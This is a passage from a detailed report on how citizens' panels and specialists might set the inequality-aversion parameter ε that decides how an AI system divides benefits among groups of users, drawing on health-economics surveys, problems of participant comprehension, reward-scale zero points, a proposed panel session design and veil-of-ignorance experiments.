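The choice between panels and specialists depends most on whether panel members understand what they are choosing. If members cannot tell what a higher ε would do, their approval is not a real endorsement and gives a developer little legitimacy. A panel whose members understand particular cases but not the formula can still choose if it works with cases.

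The stability of people's choices matters to the bootstrapping problem. If members give similar answers when an organizer changes the wording, examples or order of the questions, they have a view the developer can follow. Otherwise, the organizer is in effect choosing ε.

Who sits on a panel affects both the claim that it is a small version of the public and the objection that it lacks a mandate. A panel that leaves out the people a system serves worst would be a particularly bad judge of how much weight to give them, and careful deliberation would not make up for their absence.

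Himmelreich's complaint about cost is much stronger if developers collect a panel's recommendations and then train their models as they had already planned. If the panel's decision does change who benefits from a system, its supporters can weigh that effect against the expense, but who authorized the panel also matters more.

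## Asking citizens about cases and inferring the parameter

Citizens can judge concrete trade-offs, and specialists can then calculate the ε that best fits their judgments. This is a middle option between having a panel name a value of ε and having specialists pick one. OpenAI has used a related approach to infer written rules from people's rankings of chatbot answers. Much of the experience with inferring ε comes from health economics, where researchers want to know how much total health the public would give up to narrow the health gap between rich and poor.

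### The leaky bucket

One common way to pose the trade-off is the economist Arthur Okun's leaky bucket. Someone carries benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one in a bucket that leaks, and the question is how much can leak before the trip stops being worthwhile.

Suppose the recipient has benefit v, the giver has r times as much, and a share k of whatever leaves the giver arrives. Because a small change counts in proportion to the person's benefit raised to the power −ε, taking a small amount t from the giver lowers the power-mean score in proportion to t(rv)^(−ε), and delivering kt to the recipient raises it in proportion to kt·v^(−ε). The transfer is worth making when the rise is at least as large as the fall:

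k·v^(−ε) ≥ (rv)^(−ε), which simplifies to k ≥ r^(−ε).

If the giver has five times the recipient's benefit, all of the transfer must arrive at ε = 0, at least 45% at ε = 0.5, 20% at ε = 1 and 4% at ε = 2. The smallest share k that a panel member would accept gives their ε, which is −ln k / ln r. With r = 5, a member who would accept no less than half has an ε of about 0.43, and one who would accept as little as a tenth has an ε of about 1.43.

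All this holds only for small transfers. Suppose the giver has 50, the recipient has 10, and the proposal is to take 20, of which a fraction k arrives. At ε = 1 the score is the geometric mean, so the transfer is worthwhile if 30 × (10 + 20k) is at least 500. At least a third must therefore arrive, compared with a fifth under the small-transfer formula. A researcher who applied that formula to the answer of a third would infer an ε of about 0.68 instead of 1.

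*Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (2024) warns against confusing the two cases and proposes asking instead how far a person may fall to improve other people's lives. Under policy B (60 and 30), for instance, someone who would not let the second person fall below 27, however much the first person gained, has an ε of about 3, compared with 2 for the earlier floor of 20. The paper conjectures that this question produces higher values than the leaky bucket because people dislike losses. The obvious loss in the bucket is the benefit that leaks away, which makes helping the worse-off look wasteful, whereas in the other question it is the loss to the person whom the policy sacrifices.

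### Bounding ε from choices

A panel member can also choose between policies. In the example, preferring B (60, 30) to A (90, 10) implies that the member's ε is above about 0.3, and preferring B to C (35, 35) implies that it is below about 5.1. Any two policies of this kind tie at one value of ε, so a member's preference shows whether their own ε is above or below that value.

To narrow the range, a researcher asks about two options that tie at a value of ε inside it. The options (60, 30) and (45, 40) tie at ε = 1, because 60 × 30 and 45 × 40 both equal 1,800. The options (60, 30) and (40, 40) tie at ε = 2. A member who prefers (45, 40) to (60, 30) but prefers (60, 30) to (40, 40) therefore has an ε between 1 and 2. More questions could narrow the range further, but they are of little use once every remaining value selects the same policy. Cases with only two people or groups are easier to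 use, because with more, two options can tie at several values of ε, and one answer may leave separate ranges of ε possible.

Some members will contradict themselves. Someone who prefers A to B and also C to B has placed ε both below 0.3 and above 5.1. Survey researchers often discard such answers, which can be numerous. *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US* (Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson, 2026), which reports a survey about health programs, could use the answers of only 440 of 965 respondents. Accepting nearly consistent patterns added 32 people and left the median unchanged.

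Robson, Harlass and Brück (2026), in *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands*, kept 472 of 1,101 respondents after checking their consistency, speed and understanding of the task. The people they excluded were more often older, poorer and less educated. The researchers reweighted the remaining answers by age, sex and education, but acknowledge that this cannot correct for unobserved differences. A citizens' panel could hardly exclude its own members in this way, especially if they were also the people an AI system serves worst.

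Researchers can also treat contradictory answers as ordinary error. *Aversion to Health Inequality* (Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti, 2023) assumes that people's choices reflect their values only on average, and uses each person's repeated answers to estimate both their ε and how erratic their choices are. On a panel, a facilitator can also show a member two conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by, which is usually not possible in an online survey.

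### Learning a welfare function from decisions

Specialists could also start from decisions people have already made. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia, Shapira and Singh ask whether an outsider could reconstruct a policy maker's welfare function from past choices, such as American health officials' decisions about closing schools and restaurants during the Covid-19 pandemic. They assume the function is a power mean, possibly with different weights for different people, and that the outsider knows how much each option benefits each person. The outsider also sees either the policy maker's welfare score for each option or only which of two options the policy maker prefers. Comparisons suit a citizens' panel better, since people don't naturally give policies a welfare score.

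The proofs show that learning from comparisons takes a feasible amount of data. If the outsider knows how much weight each person carries, the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of people affected. If the outsider has to learn the weights too, it grows slightly faster than the number of people. When the policy maker's choices are randomly wrong 10% of the time, the bound on the number of comparisons rises by a factor of about 1.6, and at 40% it rises by a factor of 25.

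These guarantees limit how often the learned function is wrong about new options of the same kind, but not how far the learned p is from the true one. Two quite different values of p may give the same ranking for nearly all the sampled options but different rankings for an unusual one. A developer who used this method would therefore need to give the panel cases that resemble the choices the AI system will face.

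Pardeshi and colleagues tested their algorithm on data from WeBuildAI, a project with an American food-donation service. The data included models of how 18 donors, volunteers, recipients and staff valued sending food to each of several hundred organizations. The team chose the true p itself and generated the policy maker's judgments from the formula, adding noise. The test therefore shows that the algorithm can approximately recover a power mean when judgments follow one, but not whether real people's judgments do.

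Even under those conditions, comparisons gave less consistent estimates of p when its true value was −1.62 (ε = 2.62) than when it was 1.62 (ε = −0.62), possibly because changing a negative p alters the predictions less. Most estimates of ε from health surveys are above 1, which corresponds to a negative p.

Later work has relaxed the assumption of a power mean. In *Inverse Optimality for Fair Digital Twins* (2025), a neural network learns a fairness objective from pairwise preferences about allocating hospital resources during the pandemic. The paper does not cover several users who disagree, as panel members normally do, and defers that case to future research. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) addresses the inverse question of which welfare function a given policy maximizes, for systems in general. An answer for a developer's current model would be useful to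 a panel, because members could see what ε they would be replacing.

### Estimates from surveys

In *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016) told online survey respondents that the richest fifth of people in England can expect 74 years in full health and the poorest fifth 62. An animation explained the main points of view. Respondents then made seven choices between two government programs. The first program always added seven years for the richest fifth and three for the poorest. The second always added three years for the richest, while its gain for the poorest fell by one year with each question, from eight to two.

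The point at which a respondent stops preferring the second program determines ε. Someone who is indifferent when it gives seven years to the poorest, so that both programs add ten years in total, has an ε of 0. Someone who is indifferent only when it gives three years to the poorest, the same as the first program, follows maximin.

The 244 respondents with usable answers had a median ε of 10.95. At current levels of health, this makes a small gain to the poorest fifth worth about seven times as much as an equal gain to the richest. About 51% of respondents were prioritarian, 3% cared only about the total and 16% favored the richer group. Another 27% were so averse to the gap that they chose the second program even when it gave the poorest fewer years than the first. No value of ε can represent that preference.

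The study also applied the estimate to a decision about bowel-cancer screening. Reminding everyone to attend would add 4,000 years of healthy life per 100,000 people, and spending the same money on reminders for the most deprived would add 3,850. The targeted reminders score higher when ε exceeds 8, as its median value does.

The estimate of 10.95 is much less exact than its two decimal places suggest. The median respondent chose the second program when it offered the poorest four years and rejected it when it offered three, and the estimate comes from assuming that the switch happened at exactly three and a half. According to the conversion table in Robson, Harlass and Brück, which uses the same figures, any ε above about 7.4 fits those two choices. The choices are therefore compatible with values on both sides of the screening threshold, although most of the range is above it.

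Newer surveys with similar questions found widely varying medians for ε. Robson, Harlass and Brück found 5.36 in the Netherlands and list medians from other countries ranging from 3.5 in Norway to 27 in Australia. In Canada, the median respondent was too egalitarian for any value of ε to fit. Robson and colleagues caution that differences in wording, sampling and screening may account for some of this variation. Shimamoto and colleagues found a median of 9.1 in the United States, but about 4.5 among the 104 respondents who spent longest on the questionnaire.

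Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti instead asked 337 British participants to divide a budget among three imaginary people, some of whom gained more health from each unit than others. The median ε was 3.2, but fitting a single value to everyone's choices at once gave 1.4.

Questions about wellbeing can produce much lower estimates of ε. In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) asked 2,068 British adults how valuable it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point from different starting levels on a scale from 0 to 10. With the step from 2 to 3 set at 100, the median answer for the step from 9 to 10 was 49. The ε that best fits the answers is 0.48, though it was close to zero among people who said the question made no sense to them.

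*Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2025) used gambles on the same kind of scale and found far more aversion. Layard and Oparina compare the two sets of results by setting the value of raising someone from 2 to 4 at 100. Raising someone from 8 to 10 is then worth more than 50 in their own survey and between about 2 and 13 in the gambles, depending on how one combines the participants' responses.

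The same pattern appears in research on income. Layard and Oparina report that questions about transferring money from richer to poorer people usually give an ε between 0.1 and 0.5, while comparisons of whole societies give values from 1 to over 3. An organizer's choice between these two kinds of question would therefore determine much of the result.

The table applies five of the medians to AI policies A, B and C. The fourth column gives the weight placed on a small gain to someone who has half another person's benefit.

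| Study | What people judged | Median ε | Weight at half the benefit | Policy selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layard and Oparina | Life satisfaction, UK | 0.48 | 1.4 | B |
| Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti | Health, UK | 3.2 | 9 | B |
| Robson, Harlass and Brück | Health, Netherlands | 5.36 | 41 | C |
| Shimamoto and colleagues | Health, US | 9.1 | about 550 | C |
| Robson and colleagues | Health, England | 10.95 | about 2,000 | C |

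It would be a mistake to use any of the ε values from the health surveys in an AI system. In the English and Dutch surveys, the richer group had only 1.19 times the health of the poorer group, so even a modest preference for the poorer group implies a large ε. The median Dutch respondent valued the poorer group's gains 2.6 times as much as the richer group's. The ε implied by that answer would give someone with half the benefit 41 times the weight, which respondents never said they wanted. A panel on AI would have to judge cases in which benefits differ about as much as they do among the system's users.

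### The assumed formula and the hidden disagreement

Even with the right cases, the answers alone do not determine the formula. Robson, Harlass and Brück acknowledge that researchers using their design must assume a formula in advance and cannot tell which one describes a person best. The English study fitted its answers to both the power mean and the Kolm function, which depends on the absolute gap between people instead of the ratio. With 62 years for the poorest fifth and 74 for the richest, the power mean gives the poorest about 7 times the weight of the richest, and the Kolm function about 6 times. With 30 and 42 years, the Kolm weight would still be about 6, but the power-mean weight would be about 40. Some respondents fit neither, because many people reject a basic assumption behind such formulas, as Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021) report in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*.

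Richer data can help distinguish between formulas. When Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti compared formulas on their budget task, the power mean fitted slightly better than the Kolm function. Specialists advising a panel could fit several formulas in the same way and check whether they lead to different recommendations among the policies on offer. If they don't, the choice of formula doesn't matter.

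A median can also hide a split in opinion. In the American survey, 33% of respondents favored the richer group and 41% were too egalitarian for any ε. Only 35 of the 440 people, or 8%, gave the answer that corresponds to the median of 9.1. *Does the Gini index represent people's views on inequality?* (2024) likewise found that individual values formed two clusters, though the shape of the clusters depended on the fitting method. Disagreement is not always this polarized. *Labor Market Returns to Education and Intra-family Educational Inequality* (2026) estimated a value for each of 246 parents from how they allocated resources between two children. Of these parents, 13% followed maximin, 11% maximized the total and the rest fell in between.

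The way specialists summarize such a spread can determine which policy is chosen. Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti simulated two health policies for a population of 100,000, one with a higher average and one with less inequality. The policy with the higher average scored better under the single value of ε fitted to everyone's choices. But when they used each participant's own ε, the more equal policy scored better for 51.3% of participants. A developer given only the single value would not know that the panel was almost evenly divided.

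### Whether anyone endorsed the result

A person who answers seven questions about health programs has not agreed to a formula. The argument for consulting citizens was that a public process can show what people endorse, and an inferred ε seems to lack that endorsement. It is a specialist's description of their answers, and it commits the developer to verdicts on cases that nobody considered.

At the English estimate of ε = 10.95, if only the richest and poorest fifths are counted, no gain to the richest, not even thirty extra years of healthy life, could make up for the poorest losing one full year. The survey offered only gains, so respondents never faced this choice, and many of those who gave the median answer would probably reject the implication.

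The best reply is that the panel can review the inferred value. Specialists can show members the value, the resulting policy and its implications for new cases, including the uncomfortable ones, and ask them to accept or amend the value. A menu like the one Kim and colleagues devised would make this fairly easy, since members could compare that policy with those for somewhat higher and lower values of ε.

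Suppose the panel rejects the verdict about the lost year. The specialists could ask several more questions involving losses and fit the function again. If a lower ε matched both the old and the new answers, the panel could consider adopting it. If no value matched them all, the power mean would be the wrong formula for this panel, and it would be useful to know that before anyone trains a model on it. Rawls described a similar procedure for moral reasoning in general, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together. He called the result reflective equilibrium.

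This answers the objection only if members can realistically say no. They may defer to a number that experts have calculated from the members' own answers, so organizers should present the policies for several values of ε without marking which value was calculated. Members also need to see how much their individual values of ε differ. If a panel is as divided as the American respondents, most of its members might reject the median. Further calculation would not settle what to do then, so the members would have to argue about it and perhaps vote.

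## Whether participants understand what the parameter does

Panel members have to understand what a value of ε would do before they can accept or reject one that specialists have inferred. Research on this comes almost entirely from surveys about health and income. It suggests that ordinary people can understand the choice, though many do not at first, and that their answers depend a good deal on how researchers present it.

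### Four kinds of understanding

People can understand the parameter in at least four ways. Explanation means being able to say how the formula works, for instance why a negative power favors the worse-off. Prediction means knowing what a higher ε does. In the earlier example, it moves the developer from policy A (90 and 10) through policy B (60 and 30) to policy C (35 each), and the first person gets less at each step. Consistency means answering trade-off questions without contradicting oneself. Recognition means being able to tell whether one agrees with a principle after seeing what it leads to, including the unwelcome cases.

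An informed choice requires prediction and recognition, but not explanation. People can choose a mortgage without being able to derive the repayment formula, as long as someone shows them the monthly payment at each rate. If a panel chooses among displayed policies, prediction only requires members to read correctly who gets what. Consistent answers are useful evidence of understanding, because two contradictory answers cannot both express a member's view, but a member can also answer consistently without having read the question.

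Researchers have paid little attention to recognition. *Respondent Understanding in Discrete Choice Experiments* reviews health surveys in which people choose between options. It reports that researchers typically define understanding as knowing the terms or grasping what it means to choose, and that very few consider whether respondents engaged with the task. Researchers measure understanding mainly through pretests, rationality tests within the survey and respondents' own reports.

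### What comprehension checks catch

*Health Inequality Aversion in the United States* (Slejko, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of seven-choice task as the English health survey. Respondents first had to read a simple bar graph. They then watched a two-minute tutorial and answered two practice questions, and a wrong answer ended the survey. Of the 3,007 people who reached the practice questions, 473 (16%) got them wrong or left them unfinished.

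Of the 2,064 people who passed the check and completed the survey, 774 gave answers that matched none of the 15 patterns the researchers could interpret, for instance because they switched back and forth between the programs. These people could read the graphs, so they had at least some of the ability to predict, but their answers were not consistent as the survey defined it. Slejko and colleagues caution that such answers may not be errors. A person may find the programs equally good over a range of cases, and 39 respondents said that every pair was equally good.

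The opposite problem is harder to detect. Someone who picks the same program seven times in a row counts as consistent, but may either hold a strong view or just want to finish. In the American survey by Shimamoto and colleagues, which showed a video but did not screen for comprehension, 286 of the 440 consistent respondents (65%) picked the same program every time. In the screened survey, 351 of 1,290 (27%) did. The share who favored the better-off group was 33% without screening and 9% with it.

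Shimamoto and colleagues acknowledge that the split they found may reflect confusion as well as real polarization. The two surveys also differed in their samples and in how they described the groups, so screening may not explain the whole difference in results. Still, before concluding from a panel split into two extreme camps that the public was divided, an organizer would want to know how many members had thought about the question.

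Slejko and colleagues found that people who failed the practice questions had expressed different views about health inequality from those who passed, so screening them out may have biased the result. They suggest that a deliberative setting would give more opportunity for feedback and reflection than an online survey. A panel's facilitator can explain the task again to a member who gets a practice question wrong.

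People who do answer usually give the same answer when asked again. The 2024 review *Validity, Reliability, and Framing Effects in Equity-Efficiency Trade-Off Studies*, by Chechulina, Chu and colleagues, describes one study in which 81.1% of respondents made the same choice when researchers repeated a question. But such tests are rare. The 2026 version of the review found 122 studies of trade-offs between total health and equality, only 33 of which had examined validity, reliability or framing.

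### Answers that no value of ε fits

Some people understand a question and still give an answer that the formula rules out. Every positive ε implies the transfer principle, under which moving some benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their order, improves the distribution. In *Measurement of Income Inequality*, Amiel and Cowell (1992) used numerical examples and verbal questions to ask students whether such transfers reduce inequality, and found that not all of them accepted the principle. Amiel and Cowell (1999) reported a large international questionnaire of students that also covered rankings of social welfare.

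According to *Does the Gini index represent people's views on inequality?*, approval was especially low for transfers that did not involve the richest or poorest person. For example, if four people have 10, 40, 60 and 90, moving 5 from the third to the second gives 10, 45, 55 and 90. The two people in the middle are now closer together, but the poorest person has fallen further behind the second, and the richest, who contributed nothing, has moved further ahead of the third. Someone could therefore reasonably deny that inequality has fallen, even though the power-mean score rises at every positive ε.

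A panel member who says that the transfer leaves inequality unchanged might still want it to go ahead, because the second person needs the 5 more than the third does. Asking which distribution is more equal therefore does not establish which one a developer should choose, so an organizer should ask that directly.

Preferring less benefit conflicts more directly with the formula. In *Is more health always better?*, Abásolo and Tsuchiya (2009) revisit interviews they conducted in Spain in 1999 and published in 2004. They told respondents that people in the higher social class could expect to live 75 years and those in the lower class 70. One program added two years for both classes. The other added four years for the lower class only, and the interviewers then reduced that gain in half-year steps. When the gain reached two years, the second program gave the lower class the same benefit as the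 first and the higher class two years less. Of the 973 people with valid answers, 57% still preferred the second program.

Some of them may not have rejected the formula. Both programs leave the lower class at 72 years, so someone following maximin would be indifferent between them, and the later questions had no "equally good" option. Abásolo and Tsuchiya also worried that the small steps had led people to continue past the point where they would otherwise have switched.

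Abásolo and Tsuchiya designed a second survey to test these explanations. It let people say at the outset that the programs were equally good, and one version presented the follow-up choices in random order. It also added a choice in which the second program gave the lower class only a year and a half. This left both classes worse off than under the first program, so even maximin favors the first. They report that the new survey confirmed their earlier finding.

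### Whether explanation changes the answers

Cookson, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *E‐learning and health inequality aversion*, suspected that many people who give such answers think only about the gap and overlook total health. They recruited 60 adults in York and randomly assigned them to a paper questionnaire or a computer version with a slider that showed how each choice would affect total health and the gap. Both groups answered, watched an animated debate between characters who defended rival principles, and answered again.

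Of the 29 people who gave usable answers on paper, 22 (76%) initially took a maximin or more extreme position, but only 6 (21%) did after the video. Most of those who changed their answers became prioritarian, and the median answer still valued a small gain to the poorest fifth seven times as highly as one to the richest. Of the 30 people who used the slider, only 7 (23%) took a maximin or more extreme position before the video, and the video did not significantly change the group's answers.

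Before the video, 27% of the people who used the slider favored the richer group, compared with none of those who answered on paper. The slider started at the end that favored the rich, and some people may not have moved it far enough. The median slider answer gave gains to the poorest fifth only 2.6 times the weight of gains to the richest. People were randomly assigned to the slider or paper, so the display probably explains much of the difference between the groups, although both were small.

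The video may have persuaded people as well as informed them. Its strictest egalitarian character was labelled a "Socialist", and a "pragmatic" character who combined the other views spoke last and longest, although the egalitarian spoke first and had two turns. The paper group also completed a booklet about the video and returned to small discussion groups before answering again, so the video may not have caused the whole change. Cookson and colleagues did not ask people for their reasons, and they caution that the later answers are not necessarily closer to the truth. The experiment is good evidence that many extreme answers are unstable, but weaker evidence that they were mistakes.

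A comparison of larger surveys suggests the same. Robson and colleagues estimated ε at 10.95 in England and note that an earlier study with the same basic questionnaire found 28.9. They suggest that their own use of the video may be one reason for the difference.

The choice of example matters too. Ali, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2017), in *How robust are value judgements of health inequality aversion?*, gave 52 people in discussion groups several versions of the same trade-off. Answers changed little when gains were described as a few hours per person instead of several years, or as totals for the population. When the question was about reminders for bowel-cancer screening instead of an unnamed program, the share with extreme aversion to inequality fell by 19 percentage points. The screening question came last, so practice may explain some of the fall. Chechulina and colleagues describe another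 study in which people were less willing to hold back the most privileged in a Covid-19 scenario than in an abstract one.

In the 2026 review, 6 of the 11 studies that looked for framing or cognitive effects found no significant ones. Still, a panel on AI should probably judge a system its members can picture, such as an assistant that helps people fill in benefit forms, rather than "program A" and "program B".

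Some changes of wording also add morally relevant information. *Why are socioeconomic health inequalities unacceptable* reports two studies in which 1,321 British and American participants found gaps in life expectancy least acceptable when the stated cause was income, education, social class or neighborhood, and most acceptable when it was lifestyle or genes. If an assistant serves one group badly, a panel may likewise care whether the developer neglected that group's language or people in the group chose not to learn how to use the system. The power mean takes only the levels of benefit as input, so a single ε cannot reflect that distinction.

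### Telling a mistake from a rejection

The best evidence on people's reasons comes from Britain. In *Why object to inequalities in health and wellbeing?*, Field, Smith and colleagues (2026) held 11 online discussion groups with 53 people and telephone interviews with 15 others who used the internet little or not at all. Participants considered an imaginary island with two equally large groups, the Stripes and the Spots. In each question, they chose between an unequal outcome and an equal one. The total under the equal outcome shrank from question to question, until nobody was better off than under the unequal one.

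When asked about household spending money, with every other aspect of life equal and good, about half the participants chose the equal outcome every time. They said it was fairer and kinder, that the poorer group would resent the richer group's cars and holidays, and that everyone's basic needs were met anyway. When asked about years of healthy life, the median participant was willing to accept inequality at some point. Some argued that a society benefits from having more old people, even if only one group lives longer. When the longer-lived group owed its extra years to money, that argument became less persuasive and more people rejected inequality altogether.

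People who had misread the charts would probably not adjust their reasons to the case in this way. But Field and colleagues also report that some participants were confused by the imaginary setting or ignored an instruction not to think about how the island might change over time, and that facilitators did not always make clear that the two groups were the same size.

Some of these reasons are compatible with the formula. A participant who expects the Spots to resent the Stripes is disputing the benefit scores, because resentment would make the Spots' lives worse than the chart shows. If the scores included the resentment, the same person might accept a positive, finite ε. Field and colleagues report that participants thought fairer distributions benefited everyone, which suggests that objections of this kind were common. Other participants regarded fairness as important in itself, and no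 correction to the scores would satisfy them.

Health economists borrowed much of their approach from research on income, including the assumption that each extra unit is worth steadily less to society the more a person already has. Surveys about health have produced answers that seem incompatible with this assumption, and *A universal preference for equality in health?* gives reasons to take those answers seriously and reconsider the formulas.

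A facilitator can distinguish these cases by varying the question. For example, a developer could release an improvement that raises the first group from 35 to 50 and leaves the second at 35, but a member wants to withhold it until the second group can gain too. The facilitator first asks who would be better off if the developer withheld it. If the member answers "the second group", they have misunderstood, and a clearer chart may resolve the confusion.

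If the member answers "nobody", the facilitator can add that neither group would know how well the other was served and that withholding the improvement would not speed up work for the second group. A member who now agrees to the release was objecting to side effects, which specialists should include in the benefit scores. A member who still objects after hearing the strongest argument on the other side has a considered objection and is an egalitarian in the philosophers' sense. Specialists should not assign that person a very high ε. They could report the view separately or fit a different function, such as the one Abásolo and Tsuchiya proposed, in which the score can fall when a gain to the better-off makes the gap too wide.

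Field and colleagues found that group discussion brings out such reasons better than telephone interviews do. Discussion can also pressure people to appear generous. Ali and colleagues found that extreme aversion to inequality was 11 to 21 points less common among 83 people who answered online than in their discussion groups. Online respondents may feel freer to be honest, or they may think less carefully. Panel members could therefore discuss the cases together and record their answers in private, as participants did in the British groups.

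### The zero point of the benefit scale

Even a panel whose members understood all of this could fail to choose a policy if its answer was only a number. The weights depend on the ratio between people's benefits, so ε has no fixed meaning until the benefit scale has a zero. In the earlier example, adding 100 to every number was enough to change the best policy at ε = 1 from B to A. More generally, if engineers add c to every benefit, A beats B at ε = 1 when

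(90 + c)(10 + c) > (60 + c)(30 + c), which simplifies to c > 90.

As c grows, all the ratios approach 1, so any fixed ε gives a ranking closer to the utilitarian one. Moving the zero point up has the opposite effect. If only B and C are available and the zero point is at 29 on the old scale, B becomes (31, 1) and C becomes (6, 6). At ε = 1, B scores about 5.6 and C scores 6, so C wins. A panel that voted for ε = 1 could therefore end up with any of the three policies.

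Multiplying everyone's benefit by the same number does not affect the ranking, so any unit works as long as it is the same for everyone. The Kolm function instead depends on absolute gaps, so adding a constant to everyone's benefit does not affect its ranking, but changing the unit does unless specialists also adjust its parameter.

Answers to the health surveys show this problem. In three of the surveys, the median respondent stopped favoring the poorer group at the same point, when its gain fell to about three and a half years. But the estimates of ε were 9.1, 10.95 and 12.1, because the surveys gave different starting levels of health. The weight on the poorer group was about seven in all three. The English survey counted years from birth, with 62 for the poorest fifth and 74 for the richest. If it had counted only years after age 50, the figures would have been 12 and 24, and the same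 weight would have implied an ε of about 2.8.

Years of life at least have an obvious zero. The rewards that developers learn from human preferences do not. The standard reward model assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b)).

If the rewards are 2 and 1, the model predicts that the person will choose a about 73% of the time, and it predicts the same if they are 102 and 101. No amount of comparison data can show which pair is right. But at ε = 1, a person with a reward of 1 gets twice the weight of a person with a reward of 2, while a person with a reward of 101 gets only 1% more weight than a person with a reward of 102.

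Learning a separate reward for each person or group makes this worse, because each reward then has its own arbitrary zero. Adding 100 to the second person's benefits alone changes the policies to A (90, 110), B (60, 130) and C (35, 135). The first person now appears worse off under every policy, so maximin selects A instead of C. A panel that chose only a principle, without any number, would have the same problem. The utilitarian ranking stays the same, but it depends on the two people's rewards sharing a unit, which preference data do not guarantee either.

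Someone therefore has to decide what zero means, and the decision is partly moral. If zero is life without the AI system, the scale measures only what the system adds, and a wealthy lawyer who rarely finds the assistant useful counts as one of the worst-off users. If the scale instead measures a person's whole standard of living, the lawyer is among the best-off, and poorer users get priority even when the assistant already serves them well. A panel can discuss this choice without mathematics.

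Panels can avoid much of the remaining difficulty by choosing between displayed outcomes. If a member sees what each group would get and prefers B to A, that preference stays the same however the outcomes are rescaled. Specialists can then fit ε to the answers on whichever scale they use, provided they publish the scale with the value.

The same policy may also be best for a wide range of ε on several scales. Policy B is best when ε is between about 0.3 and 5.1 on the original scale, and between about 1.1 and 18.7 after engineers add 100 to every value. A panel whose range is 2 to 4 therefore gets B on both scales.

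This works less well for policies the panel has not seen. Someone who considers A and B equally good has an ε of about 0.3 on the original scale and about 1.1 on the shifted one. Both values fit that answer, but in a new choice between (30, 2) and (20, 9), the original scale ranks (20, 9) higher and the shifted scale ranks (30, 2) higher. A developer who expects such choices should include them among the panel's cases, or consult the panel again when they arise.

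### A session that a panel could complete

The events Ali and colleagues held in York are a useful model. They lasted three or five hours and combined presentations, discussion in groups of five or six, private questionnaires and a chance for participants to change their answers. A session on an AI system could fit into about three hours of a longer assembly.

Organizers would first have to test the materials. *Adapting a Benefit Trade-Off Instrument to Measure Health Inequality Aversion* describes how researchers revised the health task for Americans through three rounds of pretests with 11 people and then a pilot with 150. For an assistant, the benefit could be the number of requests out of 100 that it handles well for each group of users. Under Policy A, the assistant would handle 90 well for the first group and 10 for the second. The charts should show failures as well as successes, since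 Chechulina and colleagues cite research in which people's trade-offs changed depending on whether a cancer test was described by the cases it found or the cases it missed.

Members would spend the first 45 minutes learning about the system, the groups and the three policies without a formula, ending with a comprehension check that each member takes alone.

| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
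| Which policy is best for the second group? | C |
| What does each group gain or lose if the developer moves from B to C? | The first loses 25 and the second gains 5 |
| Which policy handles the most requests in total, if the groups are the same size? | A |
| Would giving the worse-off more priority move the developer toward A or toward C? | Toward C |
| Policy D handles 30 requests for each group. Who does better under D than under C? | Nobody |

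The fourth question tests prediction, and the fifth identifies members who might choose equality without noticing that it helps no one. A member who gets an answer wrong would stay on the panel, go through the chart with a facilitator, and try again with new numbers. Organizers would publish first-attempt scores so that outsiders could see how much help the panel needed.

Members would then spend 20 minutes making about eight choices in private. One choice would appear twice, with the options in reverse order the second time, to test consistency. Another would let members benefit the better-off group without making the other group worse off. If members used a slider, its starting position would vary at random.

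Small groups would discuss the choices for the next 50 minutes. They would hear a short case for each principle, without political labels and in a different order in each group. Facilitators would ask the follow-up questions that distinguish misunderstandings from considered objections.

Recognition needs the most time, because no quiz can test it. Specialists would spend 40 minutes showing members which policies their choices implied, how those policies would treat groups and situations not yet discussed, and whether a different zero point would change the result. Members would see at least one case where their answers led to an uncomfortable result, such as a large loss for most users for the sake of a small gain for a few.

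In the last 25 minutes, members would vote privately on the policies and write down their reasons. The ballot should let them rate two policies as equally good or reject the formula. Without those options, an organizer could mistake indifference for a preference, which may have happened in the first Spanish survey.

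## What people choose when they deliberate about distribution

The closest evidence on what a panel might choose comes from experiments in which people picked a distributive principle, usually behind a veil of ignorance. Small groups that discussed the choice mostly agreed to guarantee everyone a minimum and then maximize the average, a rule outside the power-mean family. In a later and larger set of experiments, people chose a principle for an AI assistant, but they were not offered that rule and did not talk to one another.

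### Groups of five behind the veil

Harsanyi expected people behind the veil of ignorance to maximize average utility, while Rawls expected them to choose maximin. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, argued that introspection could not settle this disagreement, because one thinker cannot simulate the give and take of a group decision. They analyzed 98 experiments at universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw, each with a group of five students.

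Every student read a booklet that presented four principles in this order:

1. Maximize the lowest income, which the booklet called the floor.
2. Maximize the average income.
3. Maximize the average among distributions in which nobody falls below a floor that the group sets (a floor constraint).
4. Maximize the average among distributions in which the gap between richest and poorest stays within a limit that the group sets (a range constraint).

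A sample problem in the booklet shows how the principles can lead to different choices. Each row gives the yearly incomes of five classes, and the last column gives their average if the classes are equally large.

| Distribution | High | Medium high | Medium | Medium low | Low | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,000 | $27,000 | $24,000 | $13,000 | $12,000 | $21,600 |
| 2 | $28,000 | $22,000 | $20,000 | $17,000 | $13,000 | $20,000 |
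| 3 | $31,000 | $24,000 | $21,000 | $16,000 | $14,000 | $21,200 |
| 4 | $21,000 | $20,000 | $19,000 | $16,000 | $15,000 | $18,200 |

Maximizing the average selects distribution 1, and maximizing the floor selects distribution 4. A floor constraint of $14,000 selects distribution 3, and a range constraint of $15,000 selects distribution 2.

Students first had to pass a test on the principles. In the basic version, each then made four choices alone, drew a slip of paper that assigned them to an income class, and received $1 for every $10,000 of income in that class. The slip also showed what they would have received under the other principles. Each group of five then discussed the principles for about 25 minutes on average and could propose new ones. If the group unanimously chose a principle by secret ballot, the experimenters picked a distribution that fitted it and assigned incomes at random.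 Otherwise, the experimenters picked at random from all the distributions.

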